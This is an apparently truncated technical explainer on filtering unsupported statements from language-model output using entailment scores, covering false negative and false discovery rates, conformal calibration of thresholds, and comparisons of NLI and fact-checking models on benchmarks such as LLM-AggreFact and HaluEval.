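# Filtering unsupported statements from language-model text with entailment scores and guaranteed error rates

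## The filtering task and its two kinds of error

Filtering unsupported statements is a way to make a language model's output more reliable after the model has written it. Software splits the output into assertions, a scoring model estimates how strongly some reference text supports each one, and the software deletes those with low scores. The reference text might be retrieved web pages, a medical guideline or an encyclopedia article. The filter can make two kinds of mistake, leaving errors in the answer or deleting correct material. Most of the theory therefore concerns how to choose the cut-off score from labelled examples so that the rates of these mistakes provably stay below limits the user sets in advance.

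A statement is a single assertion that someone could check separately from the rest of the text; many papers call it a "claim" or "sub-claim". It is supported if the reference text entails it, which means roughly that anyone who accepts the reference text must also accept the statement, and unsupported otherwise. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) let the user choose the reference, which can be as narrow as a single written answer or as broad as every fact that a Google search can reach. They also leave open who judges entailment. Domain experts, crowd workers or an automatic fact checker can do it, and the guarantees hold relative to that judge's labels.

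A true statement is unsupported if the reference text does not mention it. A statement can also cite a real source that does not support it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, gives the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists and the bibliographic details were right, but the paper requires that the answers not change over time. Only one phrase in the sentence was wrong, which is a good reason to check small units of text instead of whole paragraphs.

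### Why fluent answers contain unsupported statements

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use learning theory in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* to show that this training pushes models towards errors even when the text contains none. A model can learn grammar because it recurs constantly, but some errors on details that appear only once are unavoidable. Later stages of training aim to correct these errors. However, the dominant benchmarks grade on accuracy, which rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice test in which a blank answer always scores zero and a wild guess sometimes earns points. The article also reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral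 dissertation, confidently gave three different wrong titles.

Language models still make unsupported claims when they can search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran 1,000 prompts through the four companies' APIs. They split the responses into claims and had a language model judge whether the web pages behind each response entailed them. Human annotators agreed with 93% of a sample of these judgments. Upwards of 15 to 20% of all claims had no support in any page the system cited or retrieved. These claims were also less accurate on average, scoring 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims in ChatGPT's answers that the adjacent citation supported.

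In the same data, between 14 and 53% of claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok rested on pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited. A filter would label those claims unsupported if it checked them against only the cited pages, but supported if it checked them against everything retrieved. A filter's error rate therefore means little unless we know which reference text the labels are based on.

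### From a response to a filtered response

The filter starts with a finished answer, which a splitter, usually another language model, divides into statements that each make sense alone. An entailment model then compares each statement with the reference text and gives it an entailment score, here a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the reference text appears to imply the statement. The filter keeps the statements that score at or above a threshold and removes the others. In some systems, a language model then joins the remaining statements back into prose. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* that this last step can introduce new fabrications.

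Filtering can only remove material, as *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) notes in its study of filters for systems that retrieve documents before answering. A filter cannot correct a wrong date or supply a missing fact, and where later statements depend on earlier ones, a deletion can leave the rest incomplete or incoherent.

Suppose a response contains ten statements, with scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.31. The reference text supports eight of them, all but the ones scored 0.90 and 0.55. With a threshold of 0.70, the filter keeps seven statements, one of which (14%) is unsupported. It also removes two of the eight supported statements (25%).

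Those two percentages describe one response. Their expected values over responses are the two error rates that a filter has to balance:

- False negative rate (FNR) = the expected value of (supported statements removed ÷ all supported statements).
- False discovery rate (FDR) = the expected value of (unsupported statements kept ÷ all statements kept), with the fraction set to zero when the filter keeps nothing.

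A response with no supported statements has none to lose, so the usual choice is to set its FNR fraction to zero too.

Whole-response error is a stricter measure, which counts an error whenever the filtered response still contains at least one unsupported statement. The example above therefore counts as a full error, just as it would if all seven kept statements were unsupported. The rate of whole-response error can be far higher than the FDR. If each of seven kept statements had an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, about 30% of responses would contain at least one. Real errors are not independent, and the gap between the two rates varies considerably. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports both types of figure for four models of the GPT-5 generation and earlier. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses had at least one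 major incorrect claim, while for gpt-5-thinking the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The response-level figures count only major errors, so the share of responses with any error is at least that high and probably higher.

### Averages over responses and ratios over statements

The definitions above take a fraction within each response and then average the fractions. Many evaluations instead pool all statements from all responses and compute a single ratio. Fan and colleagues, for example, calculate a hallucination rate by dividing the number of hallucinated claims by the number of claims they could extract and verify. The rate was about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, the best configuration they tested.

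The two calculations can give very different results. The response above has one unsupported statement among the seven kept. If the filter keeps only one statement from a second response, and that statement is unsupported, the average of the two fractions is (14% + 100%) ÷ 2, or 57%. The pooled ratio is two unsupported statements out of eight, or 25%. Pooling gives long responses more weight, whereas averaging counts every response equally, whatever its length. Both measures are valid, but keeping one below a limit does not guarantee that the other stays below it.

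Changing the unit can even reverse a ranking. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five language models recommend software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five per package mentioned, 5.02%, and the lowest per generated response, 2.15%. The main reason for the difference is that it refused 31.51% of the prompts, and a refusal counts as a response without an invented package. An empty response also contributes zero to the FDR, so a filter that returns nothing for a third of its prompts will have a lower FDR than its remaining responses alone would give.

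### Why one limit is not enough

Moving the threshold in the ten-statement example gives these results:

| Threshold | Statements kept | Supported statements lost | Share of kept statements that are unsupported | Whole-response error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 20% | yes |
| 0.60 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% | yes |
| 0.70 | 7 | 25% | 14% | yes |
| 0.88 | 4 | 62.5% | 25% | yes |
| 0.92 | 3 | 62.5% | 0% | no |
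| 0.98 | 0 | 100% | 0% | no |

Whatever the quality of the scores, a threshold of zero keeps everything and gives an FNR of zero, while a threshold of 0.98 removes everything and gives an FDR of zero. Either limit alone is therefore trivial to meet. The empty response also passes the test for whole-response error. Mohri and Hashimoto require this, because their proof needs some output that is certain to be correct, and an output that asserts nothing qualifies. In practice, overcautious filters tend toward this empty response. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) acknowledges that a filter can meet its guarantee while keeping too few claims to be useful.

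Raising the threshold can only increase the loss of supported statements. In the table, however, the share of unsupported statements among those kept falls, rises, and then falls again. It rises because, between 0.60 and 0.88, the filter deletes supported statements while keeping the unsupported one at 0.90. Conformal risk control requires an error that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, so researchers usually use it to limit the FNR. For the FDR, they usually turn to methods without this requirement, such as Learn Then Test.

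### What counts as a positive

The meaning of FNR and FDR depends on which class is called positive. Here the positive class is the supported statement, so a false negative is a supported statement that the filter removed. Papers on hallucination detection often treat hallucinations as the positive class, because those are what the detector is meant to find. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), for example, codes a hallucinated response as 1 and guarantees a bound on the "False Negative Rate" of its detector. That bound limits how many hallucinations the detector misses, but not how many sound responses it rejects. The scores are also reversed, so a higher value means a more suspicious response, and entailment enters as one minus a probability.

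Swapping the labels does not turn a detector's miss rate into the filter's FDR. In the ten-statement example, the filter lets through one of the two unsupported statements, so a hallucination detector that behaved the same way would have a miss rate of 50%. The FDR fraction for the same response is 14%, because it divides that single mistake by the seven statements kept. The miss rate measures how sensitive the detector is, while the FDR is closer to what a reader of the filtered answer experiences. Two papers that both report a "false negative rate" of 10% may code the labels differently, which is worth checking before comparing them.

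### Choosing the threshold from labelled examples

Entailment scores alone do not guarantee an error rate. Statements that score 0.9 are not necessarily supported 90% of the time, and a threshold that works for one model's scores may be useless for another's. Developers therefore choose the threshold using a calibration set of prompts and responses whose statements are already labeled. They use this set only for that purpose, because a scoring model trained on the same examples would score them more accurately than new responses.

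The guarantees assume that the calibration examples and any new example the filter handles later are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this assumption, but a change of topic or a new version of the model can break it. Each example is a whole prompt with its response. Statements from the same response share a subject and often a source, so treating them as separate draws would overstate how much evidence the calibration set contains.

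Conformal prediction uses this assumption to guarantee an error rate by ranking scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the most widely used version of conformal prediction, split conformal prediction. The user chooses a score that is larger when the model does worse on an example, and computes it for all n calibration examples. For a tolerated error level α, the split conformal quantile is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these scores, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

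With 99 calibration scores and an error level of 10%, the formula gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the quantile is the 90th smallest score. The new example's score can't be computed yet because it depends on the missing labels. But under exchangeability, and with no ties, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when grouped with the 99 known scores. It is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of the 100 scores, which has probability 90%. The formula uses n+1 because the ranking includes the new example.

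The simplest score for a filter is one number per response. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes it as the highest claim score among the claims that the reference does not entail. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* uses the smallest threshold at which every retained claim is true, which is essentially the same quantity. In the ten-statement example it is 0.90, because any threshold above that removes both unsupported statements. If the developer sets the filter's threshold at the 90th smallest of these numbers from 99 responses, a new response has at least a 90% chance of containing no unsupported statements after filtering. This version limits whole-response error. Limiting the FNR or FDR, which are averages of fractions, requires the extensions mentioned above.

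The ranking argument does not depend on how good the scores are. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, though the output is then useless. For a filter with noisy scores, the calibration procedure would set the threshold so high that the filter removed almost all of every response. Very small calibration sets have a similar effect. At an error level of 10%, the formula requires at least nine examples. With eight, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so the only safe course is to remove everything.

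### Kept statements as a prediction set

Conformal prediction normally outputs a prediction set, a collection of candidate answers that contains the true one with a stated probability. One can view a filtered response as such a set in two ways.

One error measure comes from multilabel classification, where an image can have several correct labels at once. Angelopoulos and Bates form the prediction set from all labels that score above a threshold, and measure the error as the share of correct labels missing from it. In filtering, the labels are the statements in a response, and the correct labels are the supported statements. The prediction set is the set of kept statements, and the share of missing labels is the FNR fraction. A limit of 10% means that the kept statements include, on average, at least 90% of the supported ones. A lower threshold is the cautious choice for this measure because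 it makes the set larger.

Mohri and Hashimoto use a different set, the set of all texts that would entail the filtered response, though they never write it out. For example, they ask where Abraham Lincoln was born, with the reference answer "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". An output that says only "Kentucky" has a large set, which includes the reference answer, because any more specific place in Kentucky entails it. Naming a particular town shrinks the set, and naming the wrong town excludes the reference answer. The filtered response is correct exactly when its set contains the reference. Removing a statement makes the response vaguer and the set larger, which helps the set cover the reference even when the deletion reduces coverage of the supported statements. The cautious choice here is therefore a higher threshold.

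### On average, or with high probability

The 90% in the calculation above is an average over both the new prompt and the calibration set. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. An average over prompts can hide an uneven distribution of errors. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that is always right for one group, which makes up 90% of the population, and always wrong for the other 10%.

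The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, which matters to anyone who will calibrate once and then run the filter for months. Some draws of 99 examples produce a threshold that is too lenient, and the guarantee allows this as long as other draws are strict enough to keep the average at the promised level. For split conformal prediction with independent draws and no ties, the long-run success rate after calibration with 99 examples and a 10% error level follows exactly a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Roughly 46% of calibration sets therefore yield a filter whose true success rate is below 90%.

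A high-probability guarantee rules out most of these cases by keeping the error rate within the limit for all but a small fraction δ of calibration sets. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) gives a bound of this form for the false alarm rate of a hallucination detector, which holds with probability 1−δ once the calibration set is large enough. In the example with 99 scores, a developer could get such a guarantee by using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. The success rate would then be at least 90% for about 97% of calibration sets, but the threshold would be stricter and the responses shorter. More labels also help. With 1,000 calibration examples, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider sufficient for most purposes, the ordinary 90% quantile typically gives a success rate between 88 and 92%.

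## How an entailment model scores a statement

A calibrated filter can keep more correct text when its entailment scores are better. Filters that check text against a source often get their scores from natural language inference (NLI) models. An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise implies the hypothesis. In a filter, the premise is the source or part of it, and the hypothesis is the statement being checked.

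Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) give the usual definitions in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*. A premise and hypothesis pair counts as entailment if the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction if it is false given the premise, and neutral otherwise. The model returns a probability for each label, and the three probabilities sum to one.

### From three probabilities to one score

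Suppose a source reads, "The Harbour Museum opened in 1994. Entry costs €8. Entry is free on Sundays." An NLI model might return the following probabilities for three statements about it (the numbers are invented). The last two columns show two ways to turn each statement's probabilities into a single score.

| Statement | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | 1 − contradiction | Entailment − contradiction |
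|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in the 1990s. | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| The museum has a café. | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| The museum opened in 2004. | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.04 | −0.95 |

The source does not mention a café, so a filter should remove the statement about it. The simplest score, the entailment probability, ranks that statement near the bottom, next to the one with the wrong date. One minus the contradiction probability equals the entailment probability plus the neutral probability, so it ranks the café statement near the top. A stricter threshold, such as 0.97, would still remove the statement in this example. But calibration moves the threshold without reordering the statements, and this second score ranks supported and neutral statements by small differences in a contradiction probability that is close to zero for both.

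Lee and colleagues use one minus the contradiction score to compare a generated answer, as the premise, with the correct answer to the same question, as the hypothesis. A wrong answer often contradicts the right one, so neutral pairs are less of a problem here than when a statement may concern something the source never mentions.

Subtracting the contradiction probability from the entailment probability places neutral statements in the middle of the score range. Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, using nine datasets of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful text scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one (0.5 is chance). Subtraction raised the average AUC by 0.019, mostly because of gains of 0.091 and 0.065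 on two dialogue datasets. With the entailment probability alone, about 2,700 faithful texts scored near zero. The model had classed almost all of them as neutral, whereas nearly all the texts it classed as contradictions were unfaithful.

A text can be neutral even when annotators judge it faithful. In one example, a chatbot replies that it loves American pancakes and that they are like Scotch pancakes. The source supports only the comparison, but the annotators ignored the remark about loving pancakes. A filter that first splits the reply into separate statements has less need for the subtraction, since it can score the comparison alone.

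### Choosing the premise

Giving the model the whole source as one premise is easy but can produce badly wrong scores. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an NLI model received a full document and a three-sentence summary, and put the probability of entailment at 0.91 even though the document did not support the summary's last sentence. These models are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences, and in pilot experiments they failed on documents of 50 sentences or more.

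Laban and colleagues therefore scored every source sentence against every summary sentence. Their example gives these entailment probabilities, to which the last two rows add the maximum and the average of each column:

| Premise | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
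| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The score uses the maximum because one good passage is enough to support a statement. Averaging over the source would lower the score for every sentence about something else, so the same statement would do worse against a longer document. Laban and colleagues then average across the summary sentences because they want one score for the whole summary. Here that average is 0.67, which doesn't show that the third sentence is unsupported. A filter that deletes individual statements can skip this averaging step.

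The maximum has a weakness of its own. If each irrelevant sentence had an independent 0.5% chance of receiving a falsely high score, an unsupported statement checked against 200 sentences would have a 63% chance of getting at least one. Unsupported statements therefore tend to score higher when the source is long, although the filter applies the same threshold to all of them. To rely less on extreme values, Laban and colleagues also trained a version that uses the whole distribution of scores in each column. It reached 74.4% balanced accuracy on their benchmark, 5 points above earlier methods. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of supported texts that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.)

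Another option is to reject a statement if any passage contradicts it, however well another passage supports it. This catches some errors, but it fails when one passage qualifies another. "Entry on Sundays is free" follows from the museum's last sentence, but "Entry costs €8" appears to contradict it when read alone. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a more cautious rule in *GauntletScore*. Their commercial fact-checking system queries models from different providers and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it kept almost 3 percentage points more of the supported claims than its strictest model did alone, but caught 2 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

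Limits on input length also affect how well the scores work. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) tested a small NLI model on summaries of documents with a median length of 3,458 characters. When they used only the first 800 characters of each document as the premise, the AUC was 0.567, barely better than chance. It rose to 0.629 with 1,600 characters and fell to 0.577 with 3,200, when the typical input exceeded the model's configured length. Scoring each summary sentence against every 800-character chunk, then taking the maximum over chunks and the average over sentences, gave an AUC of 0.683 but needed about twenty times as many model calls.

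### Statements that need two passages

Short premises can give a supported statement a low score when the evidence is spread across passages. Suppose another page says that Ana Ruiz became the museum's director ten years after it opened. "Ana Ruiz became director in 2004" follows from the two passages together but from neither alone, so the maximum over single passages will be low, and splitting the statement further would not raise it.

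One remedy is to use larger premises, and another is to train models for such cases. *MiniCheck* (2024), a family of small fact-checking models, was trained on examples that GPT-4 wrote with realistic errors, including claims whose support is spread over several sentences. These models still trailed larger ones. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Seo, Han and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck with o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, which they gave nine worked examples. They measured macro F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each of the two classes and then averages the two scores. MiniCheck came close on ordinary grounded claims, at 82.0 against 85.4. The gap was wider on Hover, a dataset of claims that require several documents (74.9 against 85.3), and on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and structured data (59.3 against 75.1).

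Much of a checker's accuracy seems to depend on its training data. Seo and colleagues generated 25,200 examples by having a language model extract a fact from one Wikipedia article, write a question about it and answer the question from another article. Adding these examples to the training data for their own 8-billion-parameter checker raised its score from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench.

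### Numbers, negation and pronouns

Numbers are difficult partly because people disagree about how exact they should be. Seo and colleagues describe a statement that gives 1,000 where the document has 1000.3. About 10% of the ambiguous examples they found in existing benchmarks were of this kind. Hobbs and Hinson added a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source, but on the test data it rejected 107 supported claims while catching 29 unsupported ones.

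Negation reverses the meaning of a sentence but adds or alters only a word or two, so a score based on shared vocabulary barely changes. NLI models have a separate contradiction label for a sentence paired with its negation. However, a source does not entail that something is absent just because it doesn't mention it. The museum's description does not mention a café, so "The museum has a café" and "The museum has no café" are both neutral, and the filter should remove either one.

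A pronoun can make a statement impossible to check. For example, "This is not considered overpopulation" has no definite meaning unless the reader knows what "this" refers to. Seo and colleagues screened examples from 14 benchmarks and discarded about 42% because the statement on its own was ambiguous or unverifiable. Pronouns in the source cause a similar problem when the premise is a single sentence, because the name may be in the previous sentence.

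These models also score very short texts unreliably. Faujdar and Kadvani found that their NLI model wrongly rejected correct answers such as "two" and "Queen Margrethe II", but accepted fluent fabrications such as "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama". Turning a short answer into a full sentence before scoring it gives the model a proposition to test.

### Scoring without a source

When no source is available, a developer can ask the same language model the same question several times and compare the answers. Details the model has invented should usually vary between answers, while facts it has learned well should recur. The filter still uses an NLI model, with the other sampled answers as premises.

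Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) compare several such scores in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, using ten sampled responses per prompt. The non-contradiction probability measures how rarely the original answer conflicts with the samples. For semantic entropy, an NLI model groups answers that mean the same thing, and the score measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If a share pₖ of the answers falls in group k, the entropy is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers give 1994, 0.50 if eight give 1994 and two give 2004, and 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, if each gives a different date.

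Both of these score a whole answer. To score single claims, Chauhan and colleagues build a graph that links each claim to the sampled responses that entail it, then score the claim by how central it is in the graph. The simplest version counts the responses that entail it.

Claims in long answers were harder to judge than short answers. A classifier that combined the graph scores with the model's stated confidence reached an AUC of 0.713 on GPT-4o's claims about the world's largest rivers, judged against Wikipedia. The best combination of scores for short answers reached 0.90 on one set of mathematics questions. Agreement between samples also cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Resampling would probably have caught the chatbot that gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation, but not one that had learned a single wrong title.

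Another approach needs less computation because it uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, which requires no further samples. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) compare six such scores in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, using average precision in finding false claims. Random scores have an average precision roughly equal to the share of claims that are false. The best of the six scores reached 0.367 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.166 for random scores, and one of the six did no better than random.

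### The scorer and the label

Calibration needs two judgments of each statement, which Rubashevskii and colleagues write as separate functions. The score s(c) depends on the claim c and whatever information is available when the filter runs. The label w(c, y) says whether the claim counts as correct, and also depends on y, the correct answer or reference. Every statement the filter processes needs a score, but only those in the calibration set need labels. The scores can therefore come from a fast model that is cheap to run, while the labels come from human experts or a slower system that costs more to run.

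Their notation gives a high s(c) to uncertain claims, so their filter keeps claims with low values. An NLI model can supply either the score or the label. If the same NLI model with the same reference supplied both, the scores would separate the two classes perfectly and the filter would seem to make no mistakes, but the guarantee would only limit the model's disagreement with itself.

When a filter checks answers against retrieved documents, the entailment model and the human annotator may read the same text. The annotator's verdict determines whether a statement counts as supported, and the entailment score predicts that verdict.

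### Why a poor scorer is wasteful but still valid

A guarantee remains valid even with random scores, but how much they weaken the filter depends on which error is limited. Suppose that 80% of statements are supported and the limit on the FNR is 10%. A filter that uses random scores can meet this limit by removing about a tenth of all statements. It removes supported and unsupported statements at the same rate, so about 20% of the statements it keeps are unsupported, the same share as before filtering.

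Limiting the FDR has a different drawback. If the scores are random, raising the threshold does not change the proportion of unsupported statements among those that remain, so the system can reach an FDR of 5% only by leaving most responses empty. Lee and colleagues describe the same trade-off for systems that either return a whole answer or decline to give one. At a fixed risk level, a better score lets the system decline less often, which they call selection efficiency.

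Only the order of the scores affects which statements the filter keeps. If a model reports 0.99 where 0.80 would be accurate, but ranks the statements in the same order, calibration will set a different threshold and the filter will keep the same text. Poor ranking causes the filter to remove supported statements, and a developer can estimate this loss before deployment by running the filter on labelled data.

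### How the scorers compare

Scorers are usually tested on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled claims paired with source documents. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes it as a test of whether evidence documents support a statement. The test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, and a scorer's main result is its balanced accuracy averaged across those datasets.

*MiniCheck* introduced the benchmark in 2024, along with a 770-million-parameter model that matched GPT-4 at about one four-hundredth of the cost. Progress since then has been slow. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general open-weight model. According to Hobbs and Hinson, by November 2026 decision models held the top five places on the leaderboard, with scores between 78.5% and 79.5%. These models choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each instead of generating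 text. GauntletScore, which combines two decision models with a general frontier model, scored 79.51%, level with the best of them given its uncertainty interval of about two points. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore and do not say which models it uses.

The average covers very different tasks. All the leading systems score around 60% on ExpertQA, a set of expert-written questions, and most score between 87% and 91% on RAGTruth, which contains answers based on retrieved documents. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the labels. When Seo and colleagues corrected or removed about 16% of their examples, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine models.

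For a filter, the two rates behind balanced accuracy are more informative than their average. Hobbs and Hinson measured both on their sample of 2,992 claims. The last column below is an added calculation, which assumes that 80% of statements are supported and pools them all:

| System | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy | Kept claims that would be unsupported |
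|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% | 8.3% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% | 8.6% |
| General frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% | 6.0% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 6.4% |

The frontier model and decision model A differ by only one point in balanced accuracy, but the frontier model loses 20% of the supported claims, about twice as many as decision model A.

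Two other comparisons from October 2026 found similar ties. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev, a decision model, with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 14.1%. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims, and GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whole responses from RAGTruth. Perplexity's decision model and GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, both scored 82.7%. Perplexity's model missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. The other decision models scored from 64.0% to 82.5%, so it is hard to predict how well a particular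 model will do from its category.

These error rates depend on a default cut-off, usually 0.5, which calibration would replace. Perplexity's model might catch far more hallucinations with a stricter cut-off. With a general language model, it may not be possible to adjust the cut-off. Do Rosario and Atef could not obtain token probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, and with only a yes or no answer, a filter can follow the verdict, keep everything or remove everything. Liu and colleagues instead asked GPT-6 Sol to state a probability, which can be used to rank statements, though many may share the same value.

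An older type of NLI model can still do well compared with language-model judges. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) inserted increasing numbers of factual errors into correct answers and measured the correlation between the number of errors and each method's score. The correlation was −0.82 when Gemma 3 12B split the text and a DeBERTa NLI model scored the sentences, and −0.63 when Gemma 3 4B acted as the judge. This is only modest evidence in favour of NLI, because the Gemma models differ in size and following a trend across whole answers is easier than classifying single statements.

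### The Semantic Illusion

*The Semantic Illusion* shows how little a valid guarantee can be worth. This December 2025 study rates how suspicious a whole answer is by combining three scores with equal weights:

- Retrieval-Attribution Divergence is one minus the highest cosine similarity between the answer and any retrieved document, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
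- Semantic Entailment Calibration takes the highest entailment probability over the documents for each sentence of the answer, then the lowest of these values over the sentences, and subtracts it from one. The NLI model is BART-large-MNLI.
- Token-Level Factual Grounding is the share of content words in the answer that resemble no word in the documents.

The study calibrates only on hallucinated answers. It sorts their scores and sets the threshold near the 5th percentile, so a new hallucination has about a 95% chance of scoring above it. The formula rounds the rank up, although an exact guarantee requires rounding down, but with several hundred examples the difference is a fraction of a percentage point. The false alarm rate on faithful answers has no guaranteed limit. It corresponds to the FNR of a filter that removes whole answers.

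| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | Hallucinations caught (target 95%) | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | Written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Biographies written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

The catch rate is close to its target on every dataset. On HaluEval, however, reaching the target required lowering the threshold to 0.060, which also flagged every faithful answer. The average score there was 0.332 for hallucinated answers and 0.302 for faithful ones. With the target lowered to 80%, the threshold still flagged 90% of the faithful answers. The WikiBio figure is very uncertain because only about 8% of its 238 biographies were faithful.

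The study concludes that neither embedding similarity nor entailment can detect plausible hallucinations, and that reasoning is necessary. Its evidence about embeddings is fairly consistent, since a larger OpenAI embedding model also flagged every faithful answer in HaluEval. Its evidence about entailment is mixed. The BART score alone flagged 100% of the faithful answers, but a combination of two NLI models flagged 57% of them (95% confidence interval 46% to 68%) while catching 93% of the hallucinations. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, flagged only 7% of the faithful answers but caught just 67% of the hallucinations. The study estimates that embeddings would flag about 78% of the faithful answers at that lower catch rate. It gives no such estimate for the two NLI models, so it does not show that the judge is better than they are.

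Faujdar and Kadvani tested a single NLI model on HaluEval's question-answering task and measured an AUC of 0.795. At the threshold they chose, the model caught 62.5% of the hallucinations and, judging by its precision, wrongly flagged about 10% of the faithful answers. This is fairly close to GPT-4o-mini's performance, and the model is small enough to run on a laptop. Adding embedding similarity raised the AUC to 0.873.

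They achieved this by treating high similarity as suspicious, whereas *The Semantic Illusion* assumes the opposite. ChatGPT was asked to make HaluEval's wrong answers plausible, and these tend to overlap with the source more than the true answers do. Similarity therefore helps detect errors on HaluEval, but this may reflect how ChatGPT wrote them and may not hold for mistakes that models make unprompted. The BART score's false alarms may also occur because many correct answers in HaluEval are only a word or a name, which NLI models often reject.

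RAGTruth contains errors that models made in ordinary use, and newer scorers do much better on it. One of the decision models in Hobbs and Hinson's tests caught 83% of the unsupported claims in RAGTruth while rejecting fewer than 8% of the supported ones. The study's pessimistic conclusion about embeddings therefore applies to only some entailment models. These include small, general-purpose NLI models when the filter has to catch about 95% of hallucinations, because even the better combination discarded more than half of the good answers.

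## Limiting the share of correct statements removed

The highest threshold that keeps the false negative rate (FNR) within its limit removes the most unsupported statements. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for finding this threshold. The paper extends conformal prediction, which deals with errors that either happen or don't, to any bounded loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, such as the share of supported statements removed.

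### Choosing the threshold

For calibration response i, let the loss Lᵢ(t) be the share of its supported statements that a filter with threshold t removes because they score below t. In the earlier ten-statement example, the eight supported statements scored 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.31. The loss is 0 for thresholds up to 0.31, 1/8 for thresholds above 0.31 and up to 0.62, 2/8 above 0.62 and up to 0.74, and so on until it reaches 1 above 0.97. Lᵢ(t) never falls as t rises, because a statement that scores below one threshold also scores below every higher one.

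With n calibration responses and a limit α on the FNR, the developer picks the largest t for which

(L₁(t) + L₂(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

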